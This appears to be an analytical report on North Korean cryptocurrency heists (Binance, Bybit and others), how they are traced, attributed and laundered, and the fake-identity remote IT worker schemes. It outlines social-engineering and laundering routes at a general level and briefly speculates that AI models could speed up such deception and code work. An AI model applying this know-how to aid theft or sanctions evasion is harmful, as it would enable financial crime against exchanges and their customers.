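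| Removing traces | Original website code restored | Tools that delete themselves | Technical skill |

North Korean hackers have posed as recruiters for years. This reportedly led to the theft from Axie Infinity in 2022, and CoinsPaid, a payments company that lost $37 million in 2023, blamed a fake interview for its breach. The trick suits programmers as targets because they expect to run a stranger's code when they apply for jobs, and an employee who is secretly looking for another job is unlikely to ask the security team whether a coding test is safe.

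Tyler Reguly of the security company Fortra told Muncaster that employers should expect staff to interview for other jobs on company time, and should control what they can download and run on work laptops. But he conceded that developers' laptops are among the hardest to lock down, because developers need to install and run unfamiliar software for work.

This stage needs people who can write and speak the target's language well, stay in character on a video call and tolerate many failures. It can also require elaborate deception. Earlier in 2026, alleged North Korean groups stole $290 million from the cryptocurrency platform Drift in an operation that Greig says involved fake companies and alleged actors.

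The later stages took more technical ability, though perhaps less than Binance's description of the malware as "zero-day" suggests. That term usually refers to a software flaw that the maker doesn't know about, which can be very expensive to find or buy. Here it seems to mean malware that was new to security products, which is much easier to produce. Binance's account of the break-in describes disguised code, which an employee had started himself, and a replaced developer tool.

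Learning how an unfamiliar company worked was probably harder. In the nine days after the hackers took over the wallet engineers' computers, they had to learn which permissions were useful and how to get the signing service to accept a false request. At Safe, they had to write code that changed one customer's transactions without affecting anyone else's, and they installed it about two weeks after infecting the developer's computer. They may have prepared some of this earlier, because Safe publishes much of its software.

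An AI model could help with both the deception and the technical work in such an operation. It could write more messages in better English and build more convincing fake companies, so the same staff could approach more engineers. It could also read unfamiliar code quickly and help write a program to fit it. The technical help may matter more, because people who can work out how a wallet-signing system operates are presumably scarcer than people who can conduct an interview, and hackers who need two days instead of nine give defenders less time to notice them.

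By 2025, TraderTraitor already had people who could do all of this, so an AI model would mostly save the group time. The less capable North Korean teams that steal a few million dollars at a time could gain more, if a model let them attempt something they can't do now.

The hackers used Binance's internal AI tool to move from one employee's computer to others, so the weakness lay in what Binance had connected the tool to. This is not evidence that an AI model gave the hackers skills they lacked.

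### What victims leave out

A victim's first account is often wrong. On 30 October, Binance's *Security Incident Update* suggested that the theft might involve one engineer's compromised laptop. By 3 November the company was reporting that three engineers had been compromised and that the operation had begun in June. The first statement was properly hedged, but anyone who relied on it would have greatly underestimated the preparation involved.

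The hackers also destroy evidence. *FBI Attributes Binance Heist to North Korea's TraderTraitor* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that, according to the blockchain analysis company Elliptic, the hackers' tools at Binance erased themselves and their traces as they ran. Even a victim willing to disclose everything may therefore be unable to reconstruct some steps.

Victims have good reasons not to tell everything, since a detailed description of a weakness helps the next attacker and can get in the way of a police investigation. They also have self-serving reasons. A company that has lost billions looks better if brilliant state hackers defeated it than if it left a powerful credential on a laptop. Binance's report stresses that the theft was not "a simple phishing incident", which is partly fair, but the operation did depend on an employee running a stranger's code on a work computer.

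The account of the Bybit theft is more reliable than most because two companies with opposing interests agreed on the main point. Bybit's investigators traced the altered website code to Safe, and Safe then acknowledged that the hackers had compromised one of its developers, even though the admission damaged its reputation.

Binance's account has not yet had a comparable check. *Binance taps Google's Mandiant, others for security audit after $6.3bn breach* (Bulusu, 2026) reports that in November the company hired three security firms, Mandiant, SlowMist and Verichains, to review its security. They are well placed to find errors in its account, but Binance is paying them and will presumably have a say in what they publish. The same few firms also appear in many cases. Mandiant investigated the Bybit theft for Safe, Verichains investigated it for Bybit, and MSMT used Mandiant's research. A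 mistake by one of them could therefore appear in several sources that look independent.

The methods used in the many small thefts are also less well documented than those used against Bybit and Binance, because a small platform that loses $5 million may shut down without paying for an investigation.

### How investigators decide who did it

On 31 October, two days after the Binance theft, the FBI said North Korea "was responsible" (Radcliffe, *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*). Greig (2026), in *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*, reports that the Secret Service also blamed TraderTraitor and that the FBI listed addresses holding the stolen coins. The aim was to get exchanges and other companies to block the coins quickly, and an alert written for that purpose doesn't need to prove who the thieves are.

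Investigators usually combine several kinds of evidence:

- **Coin movements.** Thieves sometimes gather coins from a new theft with coins from an old one. Within about a day of the Bybit theft, an independent analyst had found some of its proceeds mixed with coins from an earlier theft from another exchange.
- **Technical traces.** Hackers reuse malware, servers and online accounts.
- **Methods.** The fake recruiter is an example.
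- **Secret intelligence.** Agencies may have intercepted messages or gained access to the hackers' own computers, and they seldom reveal this.

The methods used are the weakest evidence that North Korea was responsible, because journalists have described the fake-recruiter trick for years and any criminal could copy it. Coins from different thefts mixed at one address are the best evidence that outsiders can check, since whoever spends from an address must have its key. Even then, two unconnected thieves might have used the same launderer. Outsiders cannot assess the intelligence evidence at all.

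Attributing a theft to North Korea means claiming both that a particular group of hackers carried it out and that the group works for the North Korean state. The FBI calls the group TraderTraitor, and security companies use other names, such as Jade Sleet. Its link to the state is fairly secure because it is supported by years of cases and by investigators from more than one country. The evidence that the group broke into Binance was gathered in two days, and most of it is unpublished. It may have been unusually clear, or the agencies may already have been watching the group.

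Even the US government's statements about the case were inconsistent. Asked about it after the FBI's announcement, President Trump replied, "We don't know if it's North Korea", and added that investigators might still conclude that it was, according to the Associated Press. He may not have been briefed, but he also had a motive to avoid the accusation because he was hoping to restart talks with Kim Jong Un.

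Kim Yo Jong, the leader's sister and a senior party official, delivered North Korea's denial. Xinhua's *Senior DPRK official slams U.S. for defamation over Binance heist* (2026) reports her complaint that the United States blindly links her country to every major cyber incident. She also accused Washington of taking stolen cryptocurrency itself, which Greig reads as a reference to the U.S. seizure of $15 billion in bitcoin in a Cambodian fraud case.

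Her complaint has little force because investigators do not blame North Korea for every large theft, so the accusation still carries information. MSMT, for example, left out the doubtful cases. Still, investigators who expect to find North Korea may settle on it too soon, and the public cannot yet rule that out in the Binance case. The stolen coins may provide a better test. If they end up at the same addresses as coins from Bybit or DMM, outside analysts will be able to see the link themselves.

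## How much was stolen and how much could be spent

Most published totals for North Korean theft rely on several companies that trace stolen cryptocurrency through public transaction records for governments and exchanges. These totals count everything stolen, but North Korea can spend only what remains after freezes, seizures, fees and price changes. The share that thieves keep varies widely. In one case they cashed out about 0.01% of the haul, and in another they may have kept most of it.

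### How tracers follow the coins

Investigators usually start at the victim's wallet and follow each transfer from one address to the next. After a large theft, the trail can include tens of thousands of transactions, so software does most of the tracing.

One person can create any number of addresses for free, so the tracer also has to work out which ones have the same owner. This is easiest with bitcoin, because a single payment can draw on several addresses and the sender normally needs the keys to all of them. If addresses A and B fund one payment, and B and C fund another, the tracer treats all three as one wallet. On Ethereum, the blockchain that ether runs on, an ordinary payment comes from one address, so tracers rely on weaker signs, such as one address covering the fees of dozens of others.

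The blockchain doesn't record who owns an address, so tracers have to learn that from other sources. A tracer can deposit a few dollars at an exchange and watch where the exchange moves them, which identifies some of the exchange's addresses. Police find addresses on seized computers, and the FBI publishes lists of addresses after big thefts.

Once tracers have labeled an address, they can connect new thefts with old ones. MSMT links one address of a Chinese trader, Wang Yicong, to a 2024 theft from the company Irys, and another to thefts from three other companies between 2021 and 2024. These links are good evidence that he handled the money stolen from all four companies, though not that the same hackers stole it.

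Launderers try to defeat these methods. In a *coinjoin*, many strangers combine their bitcoin in a single payment, so a tracer who assumed that one person held all the keys would wrongly treat them as one owner. A *bridge* lets someone hand over coins on one blockchain and collect their value on another. The tracer then has to match a deposit with a withdrawal by time and amount, which is easy for a huge transfer at a quiet moment and much harder for hundreds of small ones. Tracers become less certain with every such step. Tracing companies keep most of their address labels private, so outsiders can check a transfer more easily than who made it.

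### Yearly totals and why they differ

No organization has published a consistent series covering 2017 through 2026, so the table below combines figures from the UN Panel of Experts, governments and TRM Labs, an American tracing company. TRM Labs published *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto* the day after the Binance theft.

| Period | Gross haul | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
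| 2017 to 2021 | Up to $1.6 billion | The Panel's $3 billion for 2017 to 2023, minus the two later years |
| 2022 | $630 million, or more than $1 billion | South Korea and a cybersecurity company, both quoted by the Panel |
| 2023 | About $750 million | The Panel |
| 2024 | $1.19 billion | MSMT |
| 2025 | More than $2 billion | MSMT for the $1.65 billion to September, the US State Department for the rest |
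| 2026, to 30 October | $7.4 billion | TRM Labs |

South Korea's figure for 2022 is almost certainly too low to be the total stolen. The Axie Infinity theft that March alone came to more than $600 million, which would leave almost nothing for other thefts that year. The 2023 figure looks more reliable, since MSMT says the 2024 total was about 50% higher than the year before, which implies just under $800 million for 2023.

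TRM Labs counts $12.8 billion stolen since 2017, $5.4 billion of it before 2026. The two monitoring bodies and the State Department put the pre-2026 total at about $6.2 billion. TRM Labs also seems to count fewer thefts. It lists 100 through October 2026, while the monitoring bodies had already counted 98 by September 2025.

Differences in attribution probably explain part of this. The Panel counted suspected thefts, while MSMT left out the doubtful ones. The tracing companies make their own judgments, sometimes quickly. When hackers took $351.6 million from the exchange Bitget in September 2026, Bitget's chief said North Koreans were likely responsible (Reddy, 2026, *North Korean cybercriminals linked to $352M heist from crypto exchange Bitget*). Five weeks later, TRM Labs listed the theft among North Korea's five largest.

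Pricing the stolen assets causes more disagreement. MSMT alone puts the Bybit theft at $1.4 billion, $1.46 billion and "nearly $1.5 billion" in different places. Another analyst might value the largely unsellable PlayDapp tokens at far less than MSMT did.

Lists of incidents may leave out many losses. The Justice Department (2026) announced in November that a single North Korean scheme using fake video calls had taken more than $400 million in 18 months. It targeted people who held cryptocurrency or worked on open-source software. Lists of hacked companies probably miss much of this money, because a person who loses savings this way may tell only the police.

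Estimates of how much each hacking group stole are even less reliable than the totals. In its list, MSMT blames TraderTraitor for a $55 million theft from the Turkish exchange BTCTurk, but in its text it cites a private company that blames North Korean IT workers. MSMT also writes in the text that another group, CryptoCore, stole at least $33.5 million from January 2024 to May 2025, but it attributes $82 million to the group over the same period in the list.

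*North Korea has every incentive to keep stealing crypto, analysts say* (Lee, 2026) reports that Chainalysis, a rival of TRM Labs, attributes nearly 89% of 2026 losses from cryptocurrency heists to suspected North Korean attacks, up from 15% in 2021. TRM Labs puts the share at 85%, up from 7% in 2020. Chainalysis also found that the average loss per North Korean attack rose from $50.65 million in 2021 to $185.65 million in 2026. That comparison is misleading because the Binance theft accounts for most of the increase. If Chainalysis's total for the year is close to $7.4 billion, its average implies about 40 attacks, and the other 39 averaged less than $30 million, so the typical North Korean theft may have become smaller.

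Chainalysis and TRM Labs both sell tracing software and investigations, so alarming figures about North Korea are good advertising for them. This incentive does not seem to have pushed TRM Labs' older totals above the monitors'. Chainalysis helped produce MSMT's totals, so a match between its figures and MSMT's is not independent confirmation.

### From coins to cash

Hackers can't usually spend stolen coins directly. MSMT describes a typical route to cash in nine steps, some of which repeat earlier ones and some of which launderers skip. In outline, they do the following:

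- **Swap.** They exchange what they stole for ether, bitcoin or another coin that no company can freeze. They use decentralized exchanges, which are programs that trade coins without opening an account for the customer.
- **Mix.** They pool their coins with other people's to hide where they came from.
- **Move and store.** They use bridges to turn most of the money into bitcoin and hold it in wallets of their own.
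- **Convert.** They change the bitcoin into USDT shortly before cashing out and send it to a broker, who supplies ordinary money.

Launderers follow this order because the funds could be frozen. USDT is easy to sell, but Tether can block it, so they hold it as briefly as possible. They also choose services that cannot or will not freeze funds.

Some laundering tools make it hard to tell which services handled the money. An *aggregator* automatically finds the best route through several exchanges and bridges, and its user may never learn which ones it used. A service can therefore appear often in the trail of stolen coins even if no launderer picked it.

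The last step depends on *over-the-counter* brokers, mostly in China, who buy coins directly from the seller instead of through an exchange. The broker takes the USDT, keeps a cut and separately pays out yuan, often into accounts with UnionPay bank cards. Some of these accounts are in the names of Chinese citizens, and North Koreans opened others with Chinese identities.

In early 2019, for example, Wu Huihui, a trader whom the US Treasury sanctioned in 2023, took in millions of dollars' worth of cryptocurrency on behalf of North Korean hackers and deposited yuan in bank accounts they controlled, according to MSMT. The coins and the yuan moved separately, so no bank had to send money abroad. China restricts how much money its citizens can take out of the country, so a broker probably has no trouble finding customers for the USDT.

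Brokers in other countries help launder the stolen money. US officials found that Huione Pay, a Cambodian payments company, handled at least $37.6 million from the theft at DMM and three earlier ones. In October 2025, the United States cut Huione Pay's parent group off from the American financial system. MSMT says that North Korea is expanding its cash-out operations mainly through Russian intermediaries.

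### Munchables and Bybit

In March 2024 an anonymous developer, probably a North Korean IT worker, took about 17,400 ether, worth $62.5 million, from a blockchain game called Munchables. The game ran on Blast, a small blockchain, and the thieves needed to move the ether to another blockchain. Bridges run by other companies allowed at most 3 ether per transfer, so moving everything would have taken about 5,800 transfers. Blast's own bridge had no such limit but required a 14-day wait, which gave other people time to intervene.

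The Munchables thieves cashed out $6,220. The next day, after talking with Blast's creator, they returned the stolen ether. Chainalysis, which reconstructed the case for MSMT, judged that the thieves understood blockchain software much better than laundering. They started trying to move the coins within two minutes of the theft, which suggests improvisation. MSMT counts the gross amount stolen for most thefts, but it leaves Munchables out of its yearly totals, so its count in this case is close to the net proceeds.

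The Bybit theft went far better for the thieves, if MSMT is right. It says in one place that they had turned all of the stolen funds into ordinary money by September 2025, and in another that they had "likely" done so. The second wording is safer. The published evidence covers only about a tenth of the $1.46 billion stolen. A Hong Kong broker had helped to cash out more than $100 million by April 2025, and a Russian broker handled at least $60 million that included some of the Bybit funds. MSMT's claim about the rest is based on unpublished information from governments.

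Even if North Korea cashed out everything it stole, it would not keep all the money. MSMT lists price changes, operating costs, transaction fees and police action as sources of loss, but it does not estimate any of them. If brokers and fees took a hypothetical 10%, North Korea would have received about $1.3 billion, and if they took 30%, it would have received about $1 billion. Price changes could matter as much as fees, because the hackers stole mostly ether and usually store bitcoin, and either coin can gain or lose a fifth of its value in a few months.

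Moving that much money probably strained the launderers. MSMT thinks they hired Chinese intermediaries to move some of it and used more North Koreans abroad than they had for smaller thefts. They still seem to have finished within about seven months.

### Freezing the Binance coins

TRM Labs counted about $6.36 billion leaving Binance's wallets on 29 October 2026, much of it in stablecoins, which issuers began to freeze almost immediately. The Arbitrum Security Council, a committee that can make emergency changes to the Arbitrum blockchain, also intervened. By the next day, TRM Labs counted nearly $2.7 billion frozen and said the attackers still held $2.4 billion in assets that have no issuer to freeze them.

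Later figures are slightly different:

| Part of the haul | 30 October | 22 to 27 November |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Nearly $2.7 billion | About $2.85 billion |
| Still in wallets linked to the thieves | $2.4 billion | $2.35 billion |
| Everything else | About $1.3 billion | About $1.2 billion |

The November figure for frozen coins comes from AsiaOne's *North Korean launderers turn to little-known crypto services to move Binance haul* (2026), and the figure for the thieves' wallets comes from Radar Digital's *Binance hack* (2026). The last row is calculated by subtraction. Most of the gap already existed a day after the theft, so weeks of laundering can't explain it. The thieves may have moved some coins through exchanges and bridges immediately. They may also have lost money by selling large amounts quickly, which drives down the price. Some of the gap could come from adding estimates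 made at different prices.

The newest official figure, from 23 November, is higher again. The US government said it had helped freeze, seize or return more than $2.9 billion, according to the Justice Department's *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion in Cryptocurrency* (2026). That is about 46% of the haul, but it combines freezes, seizures and returns of coins from several sources, so it doesn't show how much Binance has got back. Radar Digital reported that Binance would not confirm that amount. According to Law360's *FBI Seizes $1.2B In Crypto Tied To Binance Heist*, the exchange said on 12 November that it had replaced all the stolen assets. This protects its customers but does not reduce what the thieves hold.

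Freezing coins is only the first step in recovering them, because they stay where they are. On 12 November the Justice Department announced that it had court authority to seize and restrain more than $1.2 billion of the Binance coins. A restraint order forbids anyone to release property while a case continues, and a seizure gives the government possession of it.

On 23 November the department asked a federal court in Washington for ownership of more than $1.1 billion of the same money. All of it was in the stablecoin USDC, and Circle, which issues USDC, had already frozen it. This is a civil forfeiture case, in which the government brings its claim against the property instead of prosecuting a person, so the case can proceed even if the thieves never appear in an American court. No judge had ruled by 24 November, according to *US Moves to Take $1.1B in Frozen USDC From Binance Hackers* (Stone,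 2026). If the government wins, it can give the money to Binance.

According to Greig (2026), in *Feds announce seizure of $1.2 billion from Binance theft*, this $1.2 billion is part of the $2.7 billion that cryptocurrency companies had already frozen, so it should not be added to that total. The court action makes it very unlikely that North Korea will get the $1.2 billion back.

About $3.5 billion remains out of the authorities' reach, and North Korea could get no more than that unless the coins rise in price. By late November the launderers were moving the money faster. Radar Digital cited an Elliptic estimate that they had sent $149 million of bitcoin through coinjoins, and five days later AsiaOne cited one of $342 million. They also used THORChain, a network of computers that swaps coins across blockchains without checking users' identities. The FBI had asked its operators to block the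 stolen coins.

Chainalysis and Elliptic estimate that more than $600 million of the Binance money has gone through THORChain. Elliptic warned that some coins may have passed through more than once, in which case the true sum is lower. Chad Barraford, a THORChain co-founder, argued that nearly all of the trading there was legitimate and that criminals would go elsewhere if it closed. He may be right that they would go elsewhere, but presumably few other services could absorb hundreds of millions of dollars so quickly.

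Ari Redbord of TRM Labs told Reuters that the laundering could take months or years, and that North Korea would profit hugely from cashing out even a fraction. Even if the thieves lost a third of the $3.5 billion while laundering it, they would still have about $2.3 billion, far more than the total stolen from Bybit.

### Where the trail ends

The laundering steps that tracers can see cost little. TRM Labs estimates that the Binance launderers paid at most $1 million in fees on THORChain, less than a fifth of one percent of the roughly $600 million they swapped there. Poor exchange rates on big swaps would add to that cost, but any large loss most likely comes when the coins reach a broker.

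That price is set privately. The blockchain shows that a broker received $10 million in USDT, but not whether he handed over $9.5 million in yuan or $6 million. Brokers may charge more if they fear arrest and less if they are competing for a steady client. Without the broker's records or intercepted messages, an outsider can only guess at the net proceeds of any theft that reached this stage.

Tracers rely partly on inference even to decide whether cryptocurrency was sold. North Korea's First Credit Bank holds reserves in dozens of cryptocurrency wallets, according to MSMT, so a transfer to a new address could be a sale, a payment to a supplier or savings. Tracers can tell these apart only if they know who owns the address. An exchange may know its customer's name, and police can demand it, but the customer is often acting for someone else.

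Evidence of where the money goes after it reaches the broker has to come from banks and informants. Governments could follow Wu's yuan into particular Chinese bank accounts because they had bank details as well as blockchain data. His associate Cheng Hung Man, a trader in Hong Kong, used front companies to get around banks' checks, and the two men sent payments to other companies in exchange for cryptocurrency. These payments are one step closer to a purchase, but MSMT does not say what those companies sold.

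## Remote IT workers under false identities

North Korea also earns foreign currency from programmers who take remote jobs under other people's names. This scheme is easier to document than the thefts because employers keep payroll records and many of the workers' helpers live in countries where police can arrest them. Court records contain names, bank accounts and sums for a small part of the scheme, but estimates of its total size are much less certain.

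### How a worker gets hired and paid

MSMT divides the scheme into three phases: building a false identity, getting hired and getting paid.

Some workers invent an identity, using forged documents and a computer-generated face. Others steal, buy or rent a real person's identity. A forger in Pakistan has supplied workers with passports, driver's licenses, diplomas and fire incident reports. Since 2023 the workers have used Ukrainian identities more often than any others except American and Chinese ones, perhaps because Western companies want to help Ukrainians.

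The workers then apply for remote jobs or bid for projects on freelance platforms such as Upwork and Fiverr, where a record of finished work leads to better-paid projects. Some use AI tools to write applications and get through interviews. In late 2024, one worker ran at least 12 identities across Europe and the United States and used some as references for others.

Many of these workers do the jobs they are hired for. A team in Laos worked for one American software company for eight years, until November 2024. Others hold several jobs at once, and one man in Laos was working for at least three American companies in June 2024. Another rose to a senior position at an American start-up, where he commissioned up to $250,000 of work and could pass some of it to other North Koreans.

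American employers often mail a new remote employee a laptop, so a worker in China needs an address in the United States. A helper at that address receives the laptop, keeps it running and installs software that lets the worker control it from abroad. The worker then appears to the employer to be in the helper's home. A home with many such computers is called a *laptop farm*.

The employer pays the salary into an account that a helper opened or lent, or to a shell company that poses as the worker's agency. The money then moves on, often to people in China with no visible connection to the job. Western payment companies have shut down some of these accounts, so workers probably now ask for cryptocurrency more often.

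### The helpers

American helpers usually keep a small part of the money. Matthew Knoot hosted laptops in Nashville for a worker who used the stolen identity of "Andrew M." At least four companies paid more than $250,000 in wages, and Knoot received $15,100. Erick Prince, in New York, used his own company to supply workers to employers, who paid more than $943,000. Prince received $89,000. Judges sentenced each man to 18 months in prison in May 2026, according to the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Schemes*.

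Christina Chapman ran a much bigger laptop farm in Arizona. The workers she helped got jobs at more than 300 companies, and the scheme brought in more than $17 million. Fortune (2025) reports that a judge ordered her to forfeit $284,000 that was due to the North Koreans and to pay $176,850, the amount of her fees. The forfeited money was less than 2% of the scheme's total, and her fees were about 1%.

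Some helpers keep a larger share. In a Japanese case from 2020, a man sold app development work for about $714,000 and sent only about $214,300 to a company in China with North Korean ties. The gross value of the work can therefore be several times the amount that reaches the North Korean side.

Other helpers supply stolen identities. Oleksandr Didenko, a Ukrainian, ran a website where overseas workers could buy or rent them. He managed as many as 871 identities and had at least three laptop farms in the United States. A judge sentenced him to 60 months in prison in February 2026, according to the Justice Department's *Ukrainian National Sentenced in ‘Laptop Farm’ Scheme*. MSMT says he had supported at least 300 North Korean workers, and that workers lost jobs with at least two American companies after Polish authorities arrested him.

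Ukraine now has an organized market for the accounts and laptops these workers use. Brokers sell a package of verified accounts on freelance and payment platforms for an average of $120 to $160, and some rent offices with more than 50 laptops running at once. Trainers on social media sell courses on earning "passive income" by renting laptops to clients they describe as Chinese, so some of the people involved may not know whom they are helping. Arresting a broker delays the workers, but identities are so cheap that they can probably replace what they lose.

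### The Wang case

The Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme*, from April 2026, describes one such operation. Between about 2021 and October 2024, Kejia Wang, Zhenxing Wang and their partners used the identities of more than 80 Americans to get jobs at more than 100 American companies, many of them in the Fortune 500.

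Kejia Wang managed the American side of the scheme from New Jersey. In 2023 he traveled twice to the Chinese cities of Shenyang and Dandong to meet partners, including a former classmate he knew was North Korean. He supervised at least five people, including Zhenxing Wang, who together kept hundreds of company laptops in their homes.

The Wangs also set up shell companies with no staff or business, which made the workers look like employees of American contractors. The shell companies' accounts received millions of dollars from employers, much of which went to partners overseas. The scheme earned North Korea more than $5 million, or about $50,000 per employer. The Wangs and four other American helpers received nearly $700,000. The employers also had at least $3 million in legal fees, network repairs and other losses, none of which went to North Korea.

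The operation also yielded military information. Between January and April 2024, an overseas partner used a laptop belonging to a California defense contractor to access technical data protected by US arms export rules. The contractor makes AI-powered equipment. Investigators have not said whether anyone in North Korea used the data.

A federal judge sentenced Kejia Wang to 108 months in prison and Zhenxing Wang to 92 months, and ordered them to forfeit $600,000. The government had already received $400,000 of that. It had much less success recovering the money that went abroad. The 29 accounts connected with the scheme that it seized held only tens of thousands of dollars. Eight other defendants are still at large.

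Public evidence traces the money only as far as the partners overseas. According to MSMT, several North Korean state bodies, including the atomic energy ministry, have had IT teams in Dandong or Shenyang, so Kejia Wang's choice of those cities doesn't show which body got the money.

### How many workers there are and what they earn

| Source | Workers | Earnings in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| UN Panel of Experts, 2023 | 3,000 to 10,000 abroad | No estimate for that year |
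| One MSMT member, for 2021 | 3,000 abroad, 1,000 in North Korea | No estimate for that year |
| MSMT, early 2025 | 1,000 to 2,000 abroad, 450 to 1,200 in North Korea | $350 million to $800 million |
| US Treasury, March 2026 | Thousands | Nearly $800 million |

MSMT counts 1,000 to 1,500 workers in China, 150 to 300 in Russia and 20 to 40 in Laos. It estimates at most a few dozen across Equatorial Guinea, Guinea, Nigeria and Tanzania, and gives no figure for Cambodia. Some of the drop from the Panel's estimate may be real, because China has sent groups of workers home and North Korea now has better internet connections for working from inside the country. Workers based in North Korea seem to earn about as much, but they rely more on foreign helpers, so arrests abroad probably hurt them more. The decline may reverse, because Russia was planning to take in 350 to 1,800 North Korean IT workers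 in 2025.

A typical worker abroad earns about $10,000 a month, which is also the usual minimum quota, and the best earn as much as $100,000. One MSMT member says that workers must give half their income to the organization that sent them and at least another 5 to 10% to the government, and must also pay superiors and partners. They may keep as little as 5 to 10%. This is consistent with the Treasury's statement, quoted by SecurityWeek, that the state withholds up to 90%.

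The earnings of individual teams suggest that $10,000 a month is too high for many workers. One team in Laos probably earned more than $1.2 million between March 2023 and June 2024, or about $12,500 a month per worker if the six workers MSMT links to it were the whole team. But a team at a Chinese front company made just over $1 million from 2021 to August 2025, according to The Hacker News' *U.S. Treasury Sanctions DPRK IT-Worker Scheme* (2025). A contract to send 25 North Korean programmers to a company in Vladivostok promised an average of only $1,200 a month.

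The earnings estimates are also hard to reconcile with the headcounts. If each of MSMT's 1,450 to 3,200 workers earned $120,000 a year, they would bring in between $174 million and $384 million, and the higher figure barely reaches the bottom of MSMT's range for earnings. The Treasury Department's *Treasury Sanctions Facilitators of DPRK IT Worker Fraud Targeting U.S. Businesses* gives a figure of nearly $800 million, which would take about 6,700 workers at that wage. MSMT calls its count conservative, so the true number of workers may well be higher. Still, the lower half of its range for earnings looks safer. The Treasury figure adds little support for the upper half, because the United States belongs to MSMT and may have supplied that estimate.

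### When the employee steals

A programmer at a small cryptocurrency company may be able to change the software that holds its customers' coins. That is how an insider emptied the game Munchables in 2024, before giving the money back. MSMT's lists of thefts blame IT workers for ten others between January 2024 and September 2025:

| Victim | Date | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| ConcentricFi | January 2024 | $1.7 million |
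| Wall Street Memes | January 2024 | $3.85 million |
| MurALL | March 2024 | $278,000 |
| CloudAI | March 2024 | $360,000 |
| SpaceCatch | May 2024 | $200,000 |
| Nexera | August 2024 | $1.83 million |
| DeltaPrime | September 2024 | $5.98 million |
| Onyx DAO | September 2024 | $3.8 million |
| DeltaPrime, again | November 2024 | $4.75 million |
| Favrr | June 2025 | $680,000 |

The ten thefts total about $23 million, less than 1% of the total MSMT counted in that period. The true share could be higher, because MSMT could not say which North Korean group carried out eight other thefts, and IT workers may also have been behind the $55 million theft from BTCTurk. Even if IT workers committed all nine, their total would be about $178 million, or 6%.

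For an individual worker, theft can pay far better than the job. The first DeltaPrime theft was worth about 50 years of average wages. Most workers presumably refrain because they never get access to coins and because a theft would end the job and expose the false identity. A worker who has already lost the job has less reason to hold back. Mandiant found that since late October 2024, recently fired workers had more often threatened to publish their former employers' data or give it to competitors unless paid. Firing a suspected North Korean can therefore set off extortion, so a careful employer would cut off the worker's access first.

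Some workers also make money on the side. A team in Dandong that built gambling websites sold the personal data of the sites' users, and a worker in Laos posed as a woman to sell a fake cryptocurrency investment. Hackers and IT workers also share helpers. Both the hackers and an animation studio in Dalian used a Chinese man who lent his identity for North Korean accounts.

### Steady wages and rare heists

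Wages are a steadier source of income for the government than thefts, even when the totals are the same. A big theft brings in a huge sum at an unpredictable time, and stablecoin issuers or exchanges may freeze part of it before the launderers can cash it out. Wages arrive every month from many employers, so the state loses only one salary when an employer catches a worker.

Wages are better suited than stolen cryptocurrency to regular expenses, such as paying purchasing agents abroad. They also often arrive as dollars in a bank account, so nobody has to find a broker willing to buy stolen coins. But wage income grows slowly, because each additional salary requires another job, another identity and usually another helper. North Korea would need nearly 300 operations the size of the Wangs' to match the gross amount stolen from Bybit.

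In a year without a very large theft, IT workers' wages could bring in as much as hacking. The 28 smaller thefts that the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) counted in 2024 totaled about $359 million, roughly the low end of its estimate for IT wages that year.

In *US Treasury Sanctions DPRK Bankers and Front Companies Laundering Proceeds from Cybercrime*, TRM Labs identified blockchain payments that may be part of this income. Wallets belonging to Cheil Bank, a North Korean bank, received more than $12.7 million between June 2023 and May 2025 in steady payments that looked like salaries. That is about $530,000 a month, or the gross pay of about 50 workers at the average wage. TRM Labs inferred the source partly from the payment pattern, and regular transfers from a broker could look much the same.

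### The October 2026 sanctions

On 28 October 2026 the Treasury Department announced sanctions on ten people and one organization in the IT worker scheme, the First Financial and Technical Development Center, which North Korea controls and runs from Russia. The Treasury says the center's IT workers have earned several million dollars for the government, according to Newsroom America's *Treasury Sanctions 10 People and One Entity* (2026). Six of them, all in Russia, have brought in more than $750,000 since 2025. If they worked from January 2025 until the announcement, that is about $5,700 a month each, well short of the $10,000 quota.

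The other targets mostly moved money:

| Person | Role | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Ilya Boykov, Russian | Exchanged and converted cryptocurrency for Alis, a North Korean company | $3.5 million since 2024 |
| Vitold Obertas, Russian | Converted money for North Korean officials | Nearly $2 million in cryptocurrency and at least $1.25 million in other currency since January 2025 |
| Kim Ki Hyok, North Korean | Leads a team of IT workers in Russia | Nearly $500,000 in cryptocurrency transfers since 2024 |
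| Kim Hyo Dong, North Korean | Helped transfer funds | More than $100,000 since December 2023 |

Kim Ki Hyok monitors his team and makes sure it meets its earnings targets, according to *US sanctions Russians, North Koreans for laundering IT worker earnings* (Greig, 2026).

These transactions total about $7.3 million, under 1% of what the Treasury says IT workers earned in 2024 alone. Some of the $7.3 million may not be wages. The Record's *US sanctions North Korea IT worker networks in Laos, Vietnam* says that a Vietnamese company the Treasury sanctioned in March had converted about $2.5 million for Amnokgang, another North Korean IT company. MSMT, describing what seem to be the same conversions, says that Amnokgang's IT workers had directly earned only about 15% of the money.

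The sanctions freeze anything these people own in the United States and bar Americans from dealing with them. People in Russia and North Korea probably own little in the United States, so the main effect is to make foreign banks and exchanges more wary of handling their money.

### From wages to purchases

Court records are the best evidence for individual payments because prosecutors can match an employer's payroll to a bank account and the account to a person. Most of the convicted helpers pleaded guilty, so the figures in their cases were not tested at trial, but they had good reason to dispute any that were too high, because the sums affect sentences and forfeitures.

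The cases cover too little of the scheme to show its size. Prosecutors put the proceeds in the Chapman, Wang, Prince and Knoot cases at about $23 million. SecurityWeek reports that the United States charged 14 North Koreans in December 2024 over another $88 million. In October 2026 the Justice Department (2026) announced charges against 14 people in a case involving a further $3 million. Together these cases come to about $114 million over several years, part of it still only alleged, which is about a third of MSMT's lowest estimate for 2024 alone.

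Even within a case, it can be hard to tell which operation a sum of money is tied to. *DOJ charges 14 over a sprawling North Korean remote work scheme* (Otto, 2026) links the $3 million to more than 40 suspected laptop farms that agents had searched in Texas. But the Justice Department did not respond when Greig (2026) asked, for *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms*, whether the indictment and the raids were connected.

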